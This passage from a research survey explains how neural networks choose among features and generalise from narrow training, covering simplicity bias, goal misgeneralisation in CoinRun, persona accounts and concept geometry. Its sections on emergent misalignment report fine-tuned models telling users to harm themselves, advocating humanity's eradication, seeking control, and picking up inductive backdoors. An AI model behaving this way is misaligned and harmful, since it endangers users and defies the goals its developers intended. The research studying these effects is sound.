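With artificial data, researchers know exactly which features are present, how well each predicts the label, and what an optimal classifier would do. They can therefore show that changing a feature's availability alone is enough to change which feature a network uses. With photographs, they don't know in advance which features are present. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations relied on partly synthetic data because nobody had a general and rigorous definition of a feature. They provide a definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

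Artificial data also limit the concepts that a test can detect. Two colours and two shapes give four combinations. Training fixes the labels of two, and testing on the other two distinguishes only four possible rules. A network that sorted images like the test images by colour and all others by shape would pass as a colour classifier. The conflict design can detect a preference between the built-in features, but it can easily miss a gerrymandered concept whose boundary lies along a property the researcher did not vary.

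The quantities are also hard to transfer to photographs, where a 64-fold difference in α has no obvious equivalent. Hermann and colleagues looked for the same effects in Waterbirds, a dataset that pastes pictures of birds onto photographs of land or water. The type of bird matched the label 99 per cent of the time. As they made the background more predictive, ResNet-18 became much worse at classifying birds on the wrong background, and its accuracy fell far more steeply than an optimal classifier's. Enlarging the birds, deleting parts of the background or removing its colour made the network rely more on the bird.

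These results agree with those from artificial data, but they separate predictivity from availability less cleanly. The optimal classifier identifies both features without error, while a network trained on about 1,200 photographs may be unable to recognise some birds. Deleting parts of the background can also make it harder to tell land from water, which lowers the background's predictivity as well as its availability.

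Lim and colleagues tried to measure availability in photographs directly, by calculating how closely a set of labels aligns with the top eigenvectors of a network's kernel. In Waterbirds and in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, labels based on a shortcut scored higher than the correct labels. The researchers had found those shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so the labels matched its behaviour, as expected. The kernel scores are better evidence because they weren't used to choose the labels. The score can still miss a shortcut when the correct labels depend mostly on a stronger one.

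### Rules and exemplars

A network's answer to a conflicting input depends on which feature is easier for it to learn and on how many features it uses. Psychologists distinguish rule-based generalisation, which uses the fewest features that will separate the categories, from exemplar-based generalisation, which compares a new item with remembered examples on all their features. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) adapted experiments on people to tell the two apart in networks.

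Suppose green objects are called "dax" and purple ones "fep", whatever their shape. The learner sees one of three training sets and then has to name a green circle.

| Condition | Training examples | Rule-based answer | Exemplar-based answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | Depends on the preferred feature | Depends on the preferred feature |
| Zero shot | Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | Dax | Dax |
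| Partial exposure | Green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep), purple diamond (fep) | Dax | Undecided without a preferred feature |

In partial exposure, the purple diamond shows that diamonds can be either dax or fep, so a learner looking for the shortest rule concludes that only colour matters. A learner that compares examples gets no help from it in classifying a green circle, because the purple diamond and the green circle have nothing in common. The green circle still resembles the dax in colour and one of the feps in shape.

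The protocol gives two scores. Feature-level bias is accuracy in the cue-conflict condition minus 0.5, the accuracy expected from guessing. Exemplar bias is accuracy in the zero-shot condition minus accuracy under partial exposure. A purely rule-based learner has an exemplar bias of 0, because seeing some circles does not change its rule.

Dasgupta and colleagues first checked the scores on simple two-dimensional data. Logistic regression, which can learn only a straight boundary, had an exemplar bias of zero. A Gaussian process that classifies new points by their similarity to known ones had a high exemplar bias, and small neural networks fell in between.

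They then trained a small language network to judge whether film reviews were positive, using the presence of the word "film" as the irrelevant feature. In the cue-conflict condition its accuracy was only 19.7 per cent, so the network had mostly learned to detect the word. Accuracy was 84 per cent in the zero-shot condition, where no training review contained "film", and 30.1 per cent under partial exposure, where some did, which gives an exemplar bias of 0.54.

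Exemplar bias can make a more varied training set harmful. In an experiment on CelebA, a small ResNet learned to tell men from women and was tested on blond men, who were absent from its training set. It classified 60 per cent of them correctly when the training set included blond women, and 75 per cent when it didn't. When every blond person in training is a woman, hair colour helps predict the label, and the network used hair colour even though it could have fitted the same examples without it.

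Across six pairs of facial attributes, exemplar bias was larger when the irrelevant feature was easier to learn, but a fitted line implied that some bias would remain even if both features were equally easy. The researchers argue that the correlation between the features cannot explain this, because training sets with the same correlation but a different mix of combinations did not reduce accuracy. This comparison is weaker than it looks because one of those training sets included examples of the combination used in the test, which would improve any learner's accuracy.

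These networks used a feature they did not need, while those of Shah and colleagues ignored 49 features that would have helped. Ease of learning explains part of the difference, since the word "film" was easier to learn than sentiment, and the 49 features were harder to learn than the first. But a network can prefer easy features without preferring rules that use few features.

### The agent that went right

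Goals can be ambiguous in the same way. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned a reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward.

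In testing, the researchers put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills but uses them for an unintended goal.

Success rates can hide the problem, because the coin is often in the path of an agent that only moves right. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports that a trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while a program that only cycled through three ways of moving right got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent's small advantage could come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

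"Go right" is not the only description that fits the agents' behaviour. They might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level, for instance, although Langosco and colleagues report further tests that favoured "go right". The part of the system that chose actions and the part that estimated future reward learned different substitutes for the coin.

The experiment also leaves open why the agents learned to go right. Going right may be a simpler rule, since it does not require recognising a coin. The coin fills few pixels, which would make it less available. Moving right was also useful throughout the level, while the coin mattered only at the end. The experiment did not vary these factors separately, so CoinRun is weaker evidence for a simplicity bias than the experiments with artificial features. It shows that the ambiguity can affect a long sequence of skilled actions as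 well as a single label.

In a maze game, an agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, so it could not use position as a clue. It then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. In 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way to the gem, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. This matches the preference for colour over shape that Hermann and Lampinen found in image classifiers.

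In another maze the reward was a piece of cheese, which was always in the top right corner during training, and agents learned to go to the corner. When the researchers instead varied the cheese's position within a small region around the corner, agents still used location as a guide, although it no longer predicted the reward perfectly. They stopped relying on location only when the region was quite large.

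CoinRun agents needed less correction. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each level later collected coins anywhere in the level.

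## What pretrained language models generalise from narrow training

In most of the experiments with conflicting features, the networks started from random weights, so the outcome depended on what the architecture and the inputs made easy to learn. A pretrained language model, however, already has features for grammar, sentiment, topic and style, and a few thousand fine-tuning examples mostly determine which of these it applies to the new task. Its inductive bias at the start of fine-tuning comes largely from pretraining, and researchers can measure part of it in advance.

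### Extractability and evidence

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, began with a puzzle about BERT, an early Google language model. After fine-tuning on pairs of sentences, BERT would label "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences share all their words. Word overlap was a good guide in training, where one sentence did imply the other in 90 per cent of overlapping pairs. But BERT's representations also contained a better feature, which it did not use. Probes could recover who did what to whom from those representations with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

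Their hypothesis involves two quantities. In each task, a target feature t always gives the right label, and a spurious feature s usually accompanies it in training. Evidence is the share of training examples that have s without t, each of which is a counterexample to the rule based on s. Extractability is how easily a classifier can read a feature from the representations of a pretrained model. It differs from availability, which concerns the raw input. They measured it by prequential code length and compared the two features with a ratio:

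relative extractability of t = (bits needed for s) / (bits needed for t)

A ratio above 1 means that the target is easier to extract than the spurious feature.

They first trained a small network from scratch on lists of ten numbers, with "contains a 2" as the spurious feature. When the target was "contains a 1", the network stopped making errors on counterexamples once they made up 0.1 per cent of the training data. When the target was "the first number equals the last", which took about a thousand times as many bits as the spurious feature, the network still failed when a large share of the examples were counterexamples.

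They then fine-tuned five language models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 20 datasets of about 2,000 sentences each. In one, the target was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the spurious feature was a singular noun just before the verb. For each dataset, they found the smallest share of counterexamples at which a model became almost perfect. Models needed fewer counterexamples when the target was more extractable relative to the spurious feature. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and between −0.50 and −0.74 for the others. When the target was the easier feature, models used it even without counterexamples.

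Under the crossover formula for description length, the spurious rule needs about 21 more bits than the target rule to encode the labels of 2,000 examples when 0.1 per cent of them are counterexamples. The difference is about 140 bits at 1 per cent and about 750 at 10 per cent. If the target feature takes 500 more bits to learn than the spurious one, the model should therefore learn the spurious rule at 1 per cent and the target rule at 10 per cent.

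Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show extractability causes a model to use a feature. They also measured extractability by training the whole model on each feature separately, which raises the same worry about circularity as the method of Marty and colleagues. The grammar tests contained no sentences with the target feature but without the spurious one, so a model that had learned "t and s" would have passed them as easily as one that had learned t. The tests on lists of numbers did include such cases, and networks with hard targets got them wrong.

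Pretraining can also change which kind of feature a model prefers. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on sentences whose labels fit a linguistic rule and a surface rule equally well. It concludes that pretraining can teach a preference for linguistic rules, but only with abundant data.

### The same test with rewards

Developers also fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model according to a score for each text. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with this method. GPT-2 continued film reviews, and a second model scored how positive the result was. GPT-2 earned a high reward for positive text when the target feature was present and for negative text when it was absent. In one task, the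 target feature was a rating above 6 out of 10 at the start of the prompt, and the spurious feature was the word "review" before the rating.

When trained without counterexamples, GPT-2 received more reward on prompts where the two features disagreed if the target feature was relatively easy to extract. Adding counterexamples also helped, and GPT-2 needed more of them when the target was harder to extract. On prompts with only the spurious feature, it did well on the easiest task without counterexamples. To do well on the other tasks, it needed 1 per cent counterexamples for one about the words "film" and "movie", 5 per cent for the rating task, and 50 per cent for one that involved counting spaces.

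Prompts with only the target feature, which never appeared in training, gave mixed results. More counterexamples improved results on the rating task but generally not on the others. Counterexamples of the kind the researchers added cannot rule out the rule "write positive text when both features are present", because it fits every training prompt as well as the intended rule does. In the space-counting task, a high share of counterexamples hurt performance on prompts with both features. Cruz and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 had learned to write negative text every time, which is correct for three-quarters of the prompts when half of them are counterexamples.

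These results support both hypotheses for a small model and one pair of features at a time. The researchers discarded runs in which GPT-2 did badly on prompts with neither feature, so the results cover only runs in which training broadly worked.

### Hiding the language of a fact

In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) studied why language models sometimes know a fact in one language but get it wrong in another. They trained transformers with about two million weights from scratch on invented facts, such as where and when a person was born. The two artificial "languages" were sets of sentence templates that shared no words apart from names, places and years. They varied how easy a feature was to recognise while keeping the facts the same. Every model recalled facts almost perfectly in the language it had learned them in, but accuracy in the other language ranged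 from 40 to 100 per cent.

One cause of poor transfer between languages was how much a text's language revealed about the answer. Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often than German texts do, so recognising the language helps a model guess before it has learned the facts. The researchers added the same new facts to a dataset in two ways, either evening out such differences between the languages or exaggerating them. Transfer was worst when the differences were exaggerated.

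The other cause was how easily the model could recognise the language. When a model reads whole words, almost any word identifies the language. The researchers switched to single characters, so the model had to combine many of them to identify it. They compared a version where both languages were in lower case with a version where one language's templates were in capitals, which made the languages easy to tell apart again. At the same share of facts stated in both languages, the model transferred better with the lower-case version.

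How well a model transferred facts between languages depended on whether it formed shared representations early in training. A score for how similarly a model represents the same fact in both languages had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy across languages.

Blum and colleagues call ease of recognition "extractability", but their networks had no pretraining, so they varied something closer to availability. Their experiment shows that availability can affect what a network learns to keep separate, but it is not the missing causal test for fine-tuning. They also found that four existing language models answered more consistently across pairs of languages with more shared vocabulary, with an average correlation of 0.69. This is weaker evidence, because languages that share vocabulary are often related in other ways.

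### Insecure code and old bird names

Transfer between languages fails when a model keeps related things separate, but fine-tuning can also spread a lesson far beyond its examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a quick way to make money and advocated the eradication of humanity. Betley's group called this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means roughly "contrary to human values". The effect did not appear when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Other groups have since produced it by training models on bad medical advice,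 risky financial advice and even data that looks harmless.

The effect extends beyond harmful behaviour. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved as if it were in the 19th century on subjects unrelated to birds. For example, it cited the electric telegraph as a major recent invention.

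Those training examples fit a rule that uses old names only for birds, a rule that uses old words for all animals, and a rule that imitates the 19th century throughout. A person given the same task would probably choose the first. But most texts that use archaic bird names without comment are old, and they also treat the telegraph as new. Imitating the 19th century therefore follows a real regularity in what people have written, which makes it arguably natural, even though most people wouldn't expect a learner to infer it.

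### Looking for a narrower solution

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) is one of several recent attempts to explain why the effects of narrow training spread. Among other tests, the team looked for a way to train a model on the narrow task with less effect elsewhere. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on risky financial advice and varied the schedule, which controls how the size of training steps changes over time. Some schedules shrank the steps smoothly, while others periodically made them larger again, which might push the weights from one solution to another.

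They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had learned the financial data better and yet gave better-aligned answers. On 24 test questions, the largest alignment advantage was 16 to 17 points out of 100. But the largest gap among many pairs will partly reflect chance, and it shrank as the researchers added questions, to about 2 points with 320. Across the runs, models that fitted the financial advice better tended to have worse alignment scores, with a correlation as high as 0.84.

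Zhang and colleagues found no clearly better-aligned alternative at equal or lower training loss, but they tried only one model, one dataset and a handful of schedules. The loss curves of different schedules ended close together, and the researchers acknowledge that the runs may all have reached the same solution. Changing the schedule also doesn't reward a model for generalising narrowly. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a narrow solution exists or how hard it would be to reach by other means.

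Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a model's activations before the narrow fine-tuning could predict its behaviour afterwards. They recorded its activations on each test question, measured them along 150 random directions, and fitted a linear formula to predict the harmlessness of the later answers. The formula explained between 22 and 52 per cent of the variation between questions. It worked about as well with activations from the pretrained model, before any safety training. This may be partly because activations encode a question's topic, and some topics leave more room for a harmful answer than others. The earlier activations cannot explain why different datasets gave the same model different scores on the same question.

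Fine-tuning shifted the activations for test questions in much the same directions as activations for the training prompts. At a middle layer, the shifts were more similar for test questions whose activations had overlapped more with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning. This overlap explained 84 per cent of the variation in similarity, compared with about 3 per cent for random directions. At the last layer, it explained only 26 per cent. Quine thought that animals generalise according to a prior spacing of qualities, and pretraining seems to have supplied that spacing here.

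### How much depends on the measurement

Most studies of emergent misalignment test models on a small set of open-ended questions, often only eight. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold is meant to exclude gibberish, which the judge may score low for alignment.

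In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that a superficial property of the data can change the apparent result. They alternately trained a model on risky and safe financial advice. The risky advice made it broadly misaligned, as in earlier work. About 40 safe examples then seemed to cure the misalignment, and further risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. The experiments therefore reproduce the effect, although the title suggests it is an illusion. Matching the lengths removed most of the evidence that a few examples could cure it quickly and permanently.

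The choice of questions and judge matters too. Domingues and colleagues cite work showing that the measured rate changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. They built a larger test with 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, and excluded items from the same subject area as the training data. If r is the share of misaligned answers before fine-tuning and r′ the share afterwards, their measure of change is

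Δ = (r′ − r)/(1 − r).

A rise from 60 to 77 per cent gives Δ = 0.425, because it uses up 42.5 per cent of the remaining room.

They tested eight open models on 13 training datasets. The models' average Δ ranged from 0.001 to 0.565, with no clear relation to model size. The most affected model also scored 6.7 percentage points lower on ability tests after training, so some of its bad answers may reflect lower competence. The researchers suspect that the least affected model changed so little because they fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of all the weights. In that model, the add-ons left unchanged much of the part that combines information across the text.

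Rates on the usual eight questions track the overall size of the change fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but they are a weaker guide to which behaviours changed. In 68 per cent of the pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. Models fine-tuned on insecure code, the original training data for the effect, had an average rate of zero on the eight questions, yet discrimination rose by 0.18. If fine-tuning only increased one general tendency to cause harm, the behaviours should rise and fall together more closely.

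### Has the model lost its safety training?

Developers usually train a chat model to refuse harmful requests and give considerate answers. Further training on anything else might erode those habits, in which case emergent misalignment would be a return to how the model behaved after pretraining. Zhang and colleagues compared the same model at three stages. The table gives its average harmlessness scores on four of their questions, where 100 is completely harmless. The last column shows its scores after training on insecure code.

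| Subject of the question | Pretrained | After instruction and safety training | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being bored | 97.4 | 100.0 | 83.0 |
| Making a wish | 89.8 | 100.0 | 77.8 |
| Gender roles | 77.7 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| Having had enough of a husband | 67.9 | 99.1 | 93.7 |

The fine-tuned model became more harmful than the pretrained one on the questions about boredom and wishes, but on those about gender roles and the husband it kept most of what safety training had added. Neither pattern looks like a return to the pretrained state. On larger sets of questions, the scores of pretrained and misaligned models correlated at about 0.30 on average, so the pretrained state accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in the misaligned models' scores across questions. The comparison is imperfect because a pretrained model does not follow instructions well, and some of its low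 scores may have other causes.

Domingues and colleagues provide stronger evidence against general erosion. For 12 of their 13 datasets, they also fine-tuned models on the same prompts with good answers. These models showed almost no misalignment, although they had received just as much further training. Average refusal rates also changed little, by at most 6.3 percentage points across the models, and Rao and colleagues saw no strong effect on a standard test of harmful requests.

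Training on some harmless data does cause misalignment. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, fine-tuned models on unusual aesthetic preferences and on scatological ones, and found that 5.9 and 4.5 per cent of coherent answers, respectively, were misaligned. Nearly a quarter of the aesthetic model's answers were too incoherent to count, which suggests that the training did some general damage. Zhang and colleagues found broad misalignment even after training on the most upvoted answers to chemistry questions on a public forum, though less than after training on the most downvoted ones. Erosion of a model's earlier training may therefore contribute to broad misalignment, but it can't explain why a model trained on bird names would treat the telegraph as new.

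### Is the broad concept cheaper to learn?

A narrow lesson may take longer to describe than a broad one because it adds a restriction. "Give harmful advice" is a shorter rule than "give harmful advice about money and good advice about everything else", and if every training example is about money, the restriction never improves a prediction during training. The date clause in the definition of "grue" is redundant in the same way. The overlap that Zhang and colleagues measured suggests how this could work inside a model, since a change that fits the training prompts also moves the representations of other prompts unless something in training opposes it.

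This explanation covers both the bird names and the insecure code. It also predicts that mixing in good answers on other subjects should help, because they are counterexamples to the broad rule. Domingues and colleagues cite several countermeasures that reduce emergent misalignment without eliminating it. After some of them, models pass the usual tests but still misbehave in particular contexts, as one would expect if the counterexamples had made a restricted rule worth learning.

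The weak point of this explanation is its assumption that restricting the rule makes it much more complex. A pretrained model can easily tell a question about money from one about poetry, so a clause that mentions the topic might add only a few bits. Whether the broad rule is much simpler depends on the model's existing features and on which weights fine-tuning can change. Without separate measurements of the two rules' complexity, the explanation risks being circular.

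### Does fine-tuning select a persona?

Pretraining text comes from many kinds of writer, and a model has to predict all of them. In February 2026 Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Chris Olah proposed a "persona selection model", in which a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining and later training selects among them. On this view, fine-tuning examples are evidence about which character is speaking. Someone who knowingly hands over insecure code is probably careless or malicious, and such people behave badly in other ways too.

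Bayes' rule shows why a small dataset could be enough to shift a model towards a malicious character. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a helpful character over a malicious one, and each example is twice as likely to come from the malicious one. Ten examples multiply the odds of the malicious character by 2^10 = 1,024, which makes the two about equally likely, and twenty make the malicious one about 1,000 times as likely. If the user wants insecure code for a security class, a helpful character would write it too, so each example is about equally likely to come from either character and the odds barely move. This fits the result of Betley's control experiment, which is hard to explain by the code alone.

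Models' internal activations also provide evidence. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a feature associated with toxic characters was the strongest predictor of emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) added a direction to the activations of a model that had not been narrowly fine-tuned. Larger additions made the model's answers more misaligned but left them fluent. The capacity for this behaviour therefore existed before the narrow training. But the same result would follow if the direction represented harmfulness in general, or if adding it suppressed the effects of safety training.

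Persona selection is compatible with a preference for rules that are easy to learn, because a character the model already represents could make a broad rule short. The persona would then be a human-like concept that pretraining has made simple for the model, although an outside measure such as program length might count it as very complex. The persona explanation also predicts that the traits that appear together after fine-tuning should be those that go together in the writers or characters the model has learned from.

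That claim is easy to fit to results after the fact, since one can imagine a character with almost any set of traits. Zhang and colleagues note that describing a model's behaviour as a persona may capture correlations without identifying a mechanism. The OpenAI team found that models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice tended to recommend harmful actions. A single malicious persona would not produce both patterns. Before fine-tuning, a researcher could test the claim by naming the persona that a dataset implies and predicting which of the eight behaviours measured by Domingues and colleagues will change most.

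## Whether concepts form regular regions and directions

The persona explanation assumes that a model's representations already have some order before fine-tuning. A model's activations for one input are a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A concept might correspond to the region of that space that contains its instances, or to the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. If networks favour natural concepts, these regions and directions might be regular, and researchers have looked for both.

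### Convex regions and the hue of an emerald

The Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed in 1990 that natural concepts are convex regions of a similarity space. A region is convex if it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. If two shades are both green, for example, so is every shade between them. Each dimension of this space is a quality by which people compare things, and things that seem more alike lie closer together. In *The Geometry and Dynamics of Meaning*, Gärdenfors sorts the dimensions into domains such as colour, shape and force.

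*Spaces in the Brain* gives two reasons to expect convexity: convex categories are easier to learn, and they make communication more effective. Convexity also follows if people classify a thing by its nearest prototype (a category's most typical example). The points nearer to one prototype than to another all lie on one side of a flat boundary, and a region that lies on one side of each of its flat boundaries is convex.

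Grue fails the convexity test in a space that people would find ordinary. One dimension is hue, measured in degrees around the colour wheel, with green at 120, turquoise at 180 and blue at 240. The other is the date when someone first examines the object. Green is a band around 120 that runs through all dates, so it is convex. Grue is the green band before the critical date and the blue band after it. An emerald first examined ten years before that date and a sapphire first examined ten years after it are both grue. The point halfway between them is a turquoise object first examined on the critical date, which is not grue.

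The result reverses if we choose a different colour dimension. Let h′ equal the hue h for objects examined before the date and 360 − h for all others, which swaps green and blue after the date. Grue is now a single band around 120, while green is split into bands around 120 and 240, so grue is convex and green is not. Gärdenfors's theory avoids this by taking the space from human similarity judgements, since people find two green stones alike whatever the date. But that makes convexity a test of whether a concept is human-like, and gives no separate reason to think that the space matches the world.

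Some arbitrary concepts also pass the convexity test. The overlap of two convex regions is always convex, so "green and examined in March 2019" passes. Grue fails because it joins two regions with "or". The equal slices in Thorn and Schurz's simulation were also convex, although they did worse than the similarity-based categories when samples were small.

### Measuring convexity inside networks

A network supplies its own space, because researchers can record its activations at every layer. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, measured convexity there in two ways. The first uses the ordinary definition, which they call Euclidean convexity. A set S is convex if, for any x and y in S and any t from 0 to 1,

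tx + (1 − t)y is also in S.

They took two inputs that the network put in the same class, calculated ten evenly spaced points on the line between their activations, and fed each point through the remaining layers. The score is the share of points that the network still put in that class.

Activations from real inputs may lie only on a curved sheet within the space, in which case a straight line passes through points that no input would produce. The second measure, graph convexity, therefore uses only recorded activations. The researchers linked each point to its ten nearest neighbours and found the shortest path through these links between two members of a class. The score is the share of points on that path that belong to the same class. A horseshoe-shaped class can score well on this measure and badly on the first, while a class in two separate clumps can do the opposite.

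They tested five pretrained models before and after fine-tuning. For the "before" tests, they trained only a final linear layer to predict the classes. The baseline is the pretrained model's graph score with random class labels.

| Data | Model | Classes | Baseline | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | data2vec | 1,000 | 0.1% | 47% | 84% |
| Wrist movements | ResNet | 4 | 25% | 72% | 77% |
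| Spoken digits | wav2vec 2.0 | 10 | 9% | 64% | 99.9% |
| Newsgroup posts | RoBERTa | 20 | 5% | 60% | 69% |
| Blood cells | I-JEPA | 8 | 13% | 85% | 94% |

All scores were well above the baselines, and fine-tuning generally raised them. Convexity tended to increase from the first layer to the last, though not always on both measures. In the pretrained text model, Euclidean convexity rose sharply in the second half of the network while graph convexity stayed roughly level. For wrist movements, Euclidean convexity was already about 80 per cent at the first layer measured. For blood cells, graph convexity levelled off at 78.4 per cent in the pretrained model and 98.9 per cent in the fine-tuned one.

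Tětková and colleagues prove that Euclidean convexity always reaches 100 per cent at the last layer, because these networks compute a weighted sum for each class there and pick the largest. If class A has a larger sum than class B at two points, it also has a larger sum everywhere on the line between them. Convexity at the last layer therefore can't distinguish natural concepts from unnatural ones. A network trained to sort objects into grue and not grue would have a perfectly convex region for grue at that layer. Only the earlier layers could reveal a difference, and the researchers did not test gerrymandered classes in those layers. Random labels are also an easy baseline, because any network that treats similar inputs similarly will beat it.

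They also tested Gärdenfors's claim about learning by checking whether classes that were more convex before fine-tuning had higher recall afterwards (recall is the share of a class's members that the model identifies correctly). The correlations were 0.22 for graph convexity and 0.24 for Euclidean convexity, so convexity accounts for only about 5 or 6 per cent of the variation in recall, though they describe the association as strong. The figures also pool classes from all five datasets, whose scores are not directly comparable, and the spoken-digit model made almost no errors, which left little variation to explain. *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on image models, reports that convexity also correlates with how well a model's representations agree with human behaviour.

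### The linear representation hypothesis

Much research on language models assumes a stricter kind of regularity. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and a model combines concepts by adding their directions together. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes this as

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ,

where h is the activation and each c is the vector for one concept. In the classic example, the step from "queen" to "king" is roughly parallel to the step from "woman" to "man". If so, one probe can detect the concept in many contexts, and adding one vector can change it, though a direction that a probe can find is not always one that the model uses.

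A concept of this kind is also convex if its instances are the points beyond some threshold along the direction. But not every convex region has this form, since a small round region is also convex.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) derives predictions from the hypothesis. Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a learned list. With a longer list, narrower features may replace a broad one such as "bird", which makes the features look like artefacts of the list's length. But if a fixed stock of features exists, the broad feature should return when the list becomes longer still. The paper reports instances of this in language models. These instances support the hypothesis better than another successful probe would, because few people would have expected the broad feature to return without the theory.

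### An exact solution for shape and colour

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, study how such directions form during training. Each input in their model has a shape, with s = 1 for squares and −1 for circles, and a colour, with c = 1 for red and −1 for blue. We can write the average activation for each of the four combinations as

v₀ + s v_S + c v_C + sc v_SC.

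The vector v_S corresponds to shape and v_C to colour. The last term, the interaction, separates red squares and blue circles from red circles and blue squares. The first group fits the rule "square if red, circle if blue", which has the same form as the definition of grue.

The step from circle to square is 2(v_S + v_SC) among red objects and 2(v_S − v_SC) among blue ones. Abstraction, written α, is the cosine of the angle between these two steps. It is 1 if they are parallel, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The model assumes that v_S and v_SC are at right angles, which gives

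α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), where ν = |v_SC|²/|v_S|².

A lower α makes probes less reliable in new contexts. Suppose a probe learns to tell squares from circles using only red objects, and misclassifies 2.3 per cent of blue ones when α is 1. By the paper's formula, it would misclassify about 16 per cent of them if α were 0.5, and would do no better than guessing if α were 0.

The network has two layers and no activation function, and its output weights are always the best ones for the current hidden layer. Let λ be the squared size of a component, in suitable units. Each component then follows its own equation:

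dλ/dt = kλ/(1 + λ)²

The rate k is proportional to the component's strength in the inputs multiplied by its strength in the targets. λ grows exponentially while it is small, so the component with the larger k pulls far ahead. Once λ is large, its growth slows to about k/λ and the weaker component starts to catch up. The table shows an example in which k is 1 for shape and 0.04 for the interaction.

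| Time | Shape | Interaction | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 24 | 4 | 0.003 | 0.999 |
| 520 | 30 | 3.4 | 0.80 |
| 5,210 | 100 | 18 | 0.69 |

Abstraction rises almost to 1 and then slowly falls towards 0.67. In general, ν ends at the square root of the ratio between the two rates, which is 0.2 here. Smaller initial weights bring the peak closer to 1 and make it last longer, so a training run may stop before the decline is visible. With very large initial weights, abstraction never exceeds its final value.

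In this model, abstraction reaches 1 by the end of training only if the interaction is absent from the inputs or from the targets. A classifier with separate outputs for shape and colour meets this condition, which agrees with earlier proofs that training leads to perfect abstraction. A language model may not meet it, because each target is one word out of many that could have come next. The theory also predicts higher abstraction in later layers and deeper networks when the targets are more abstract than the inputs.

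Activation functions are another obstacle. Yang and colleagues prove that, in infinitely wide networks, applying ReLU or a smooth S-shaped function either preserves abstraction or brings it closer to zero. During training, ReLU also makes abstraction depend more on the inputs and less on the targets. If the interaction is extremely strong in the inputs, the two shape directions can end up opposite even when the targets contain no interaction.

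In small image networks trained on rendered coloured shapes, the results matched the predictions about depth, layers and initial weights in direction but not in size. The researchers also tested the effect of activation functions in Gemma 4, an open language model from Google. They removed the activation function from the block just before the point of measurement and compared directions for 18 bilingual concepts, such as the step from an English word to its Spanish translation. Abstraction rose for all 18. Probe accuracy on new cases improved or held steady for 17, but the average gain was only about one percentage point. The test supports the theorem but does not show that activation functions are the main reason real models fall short of 1.

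### Two networks that draw the same skull

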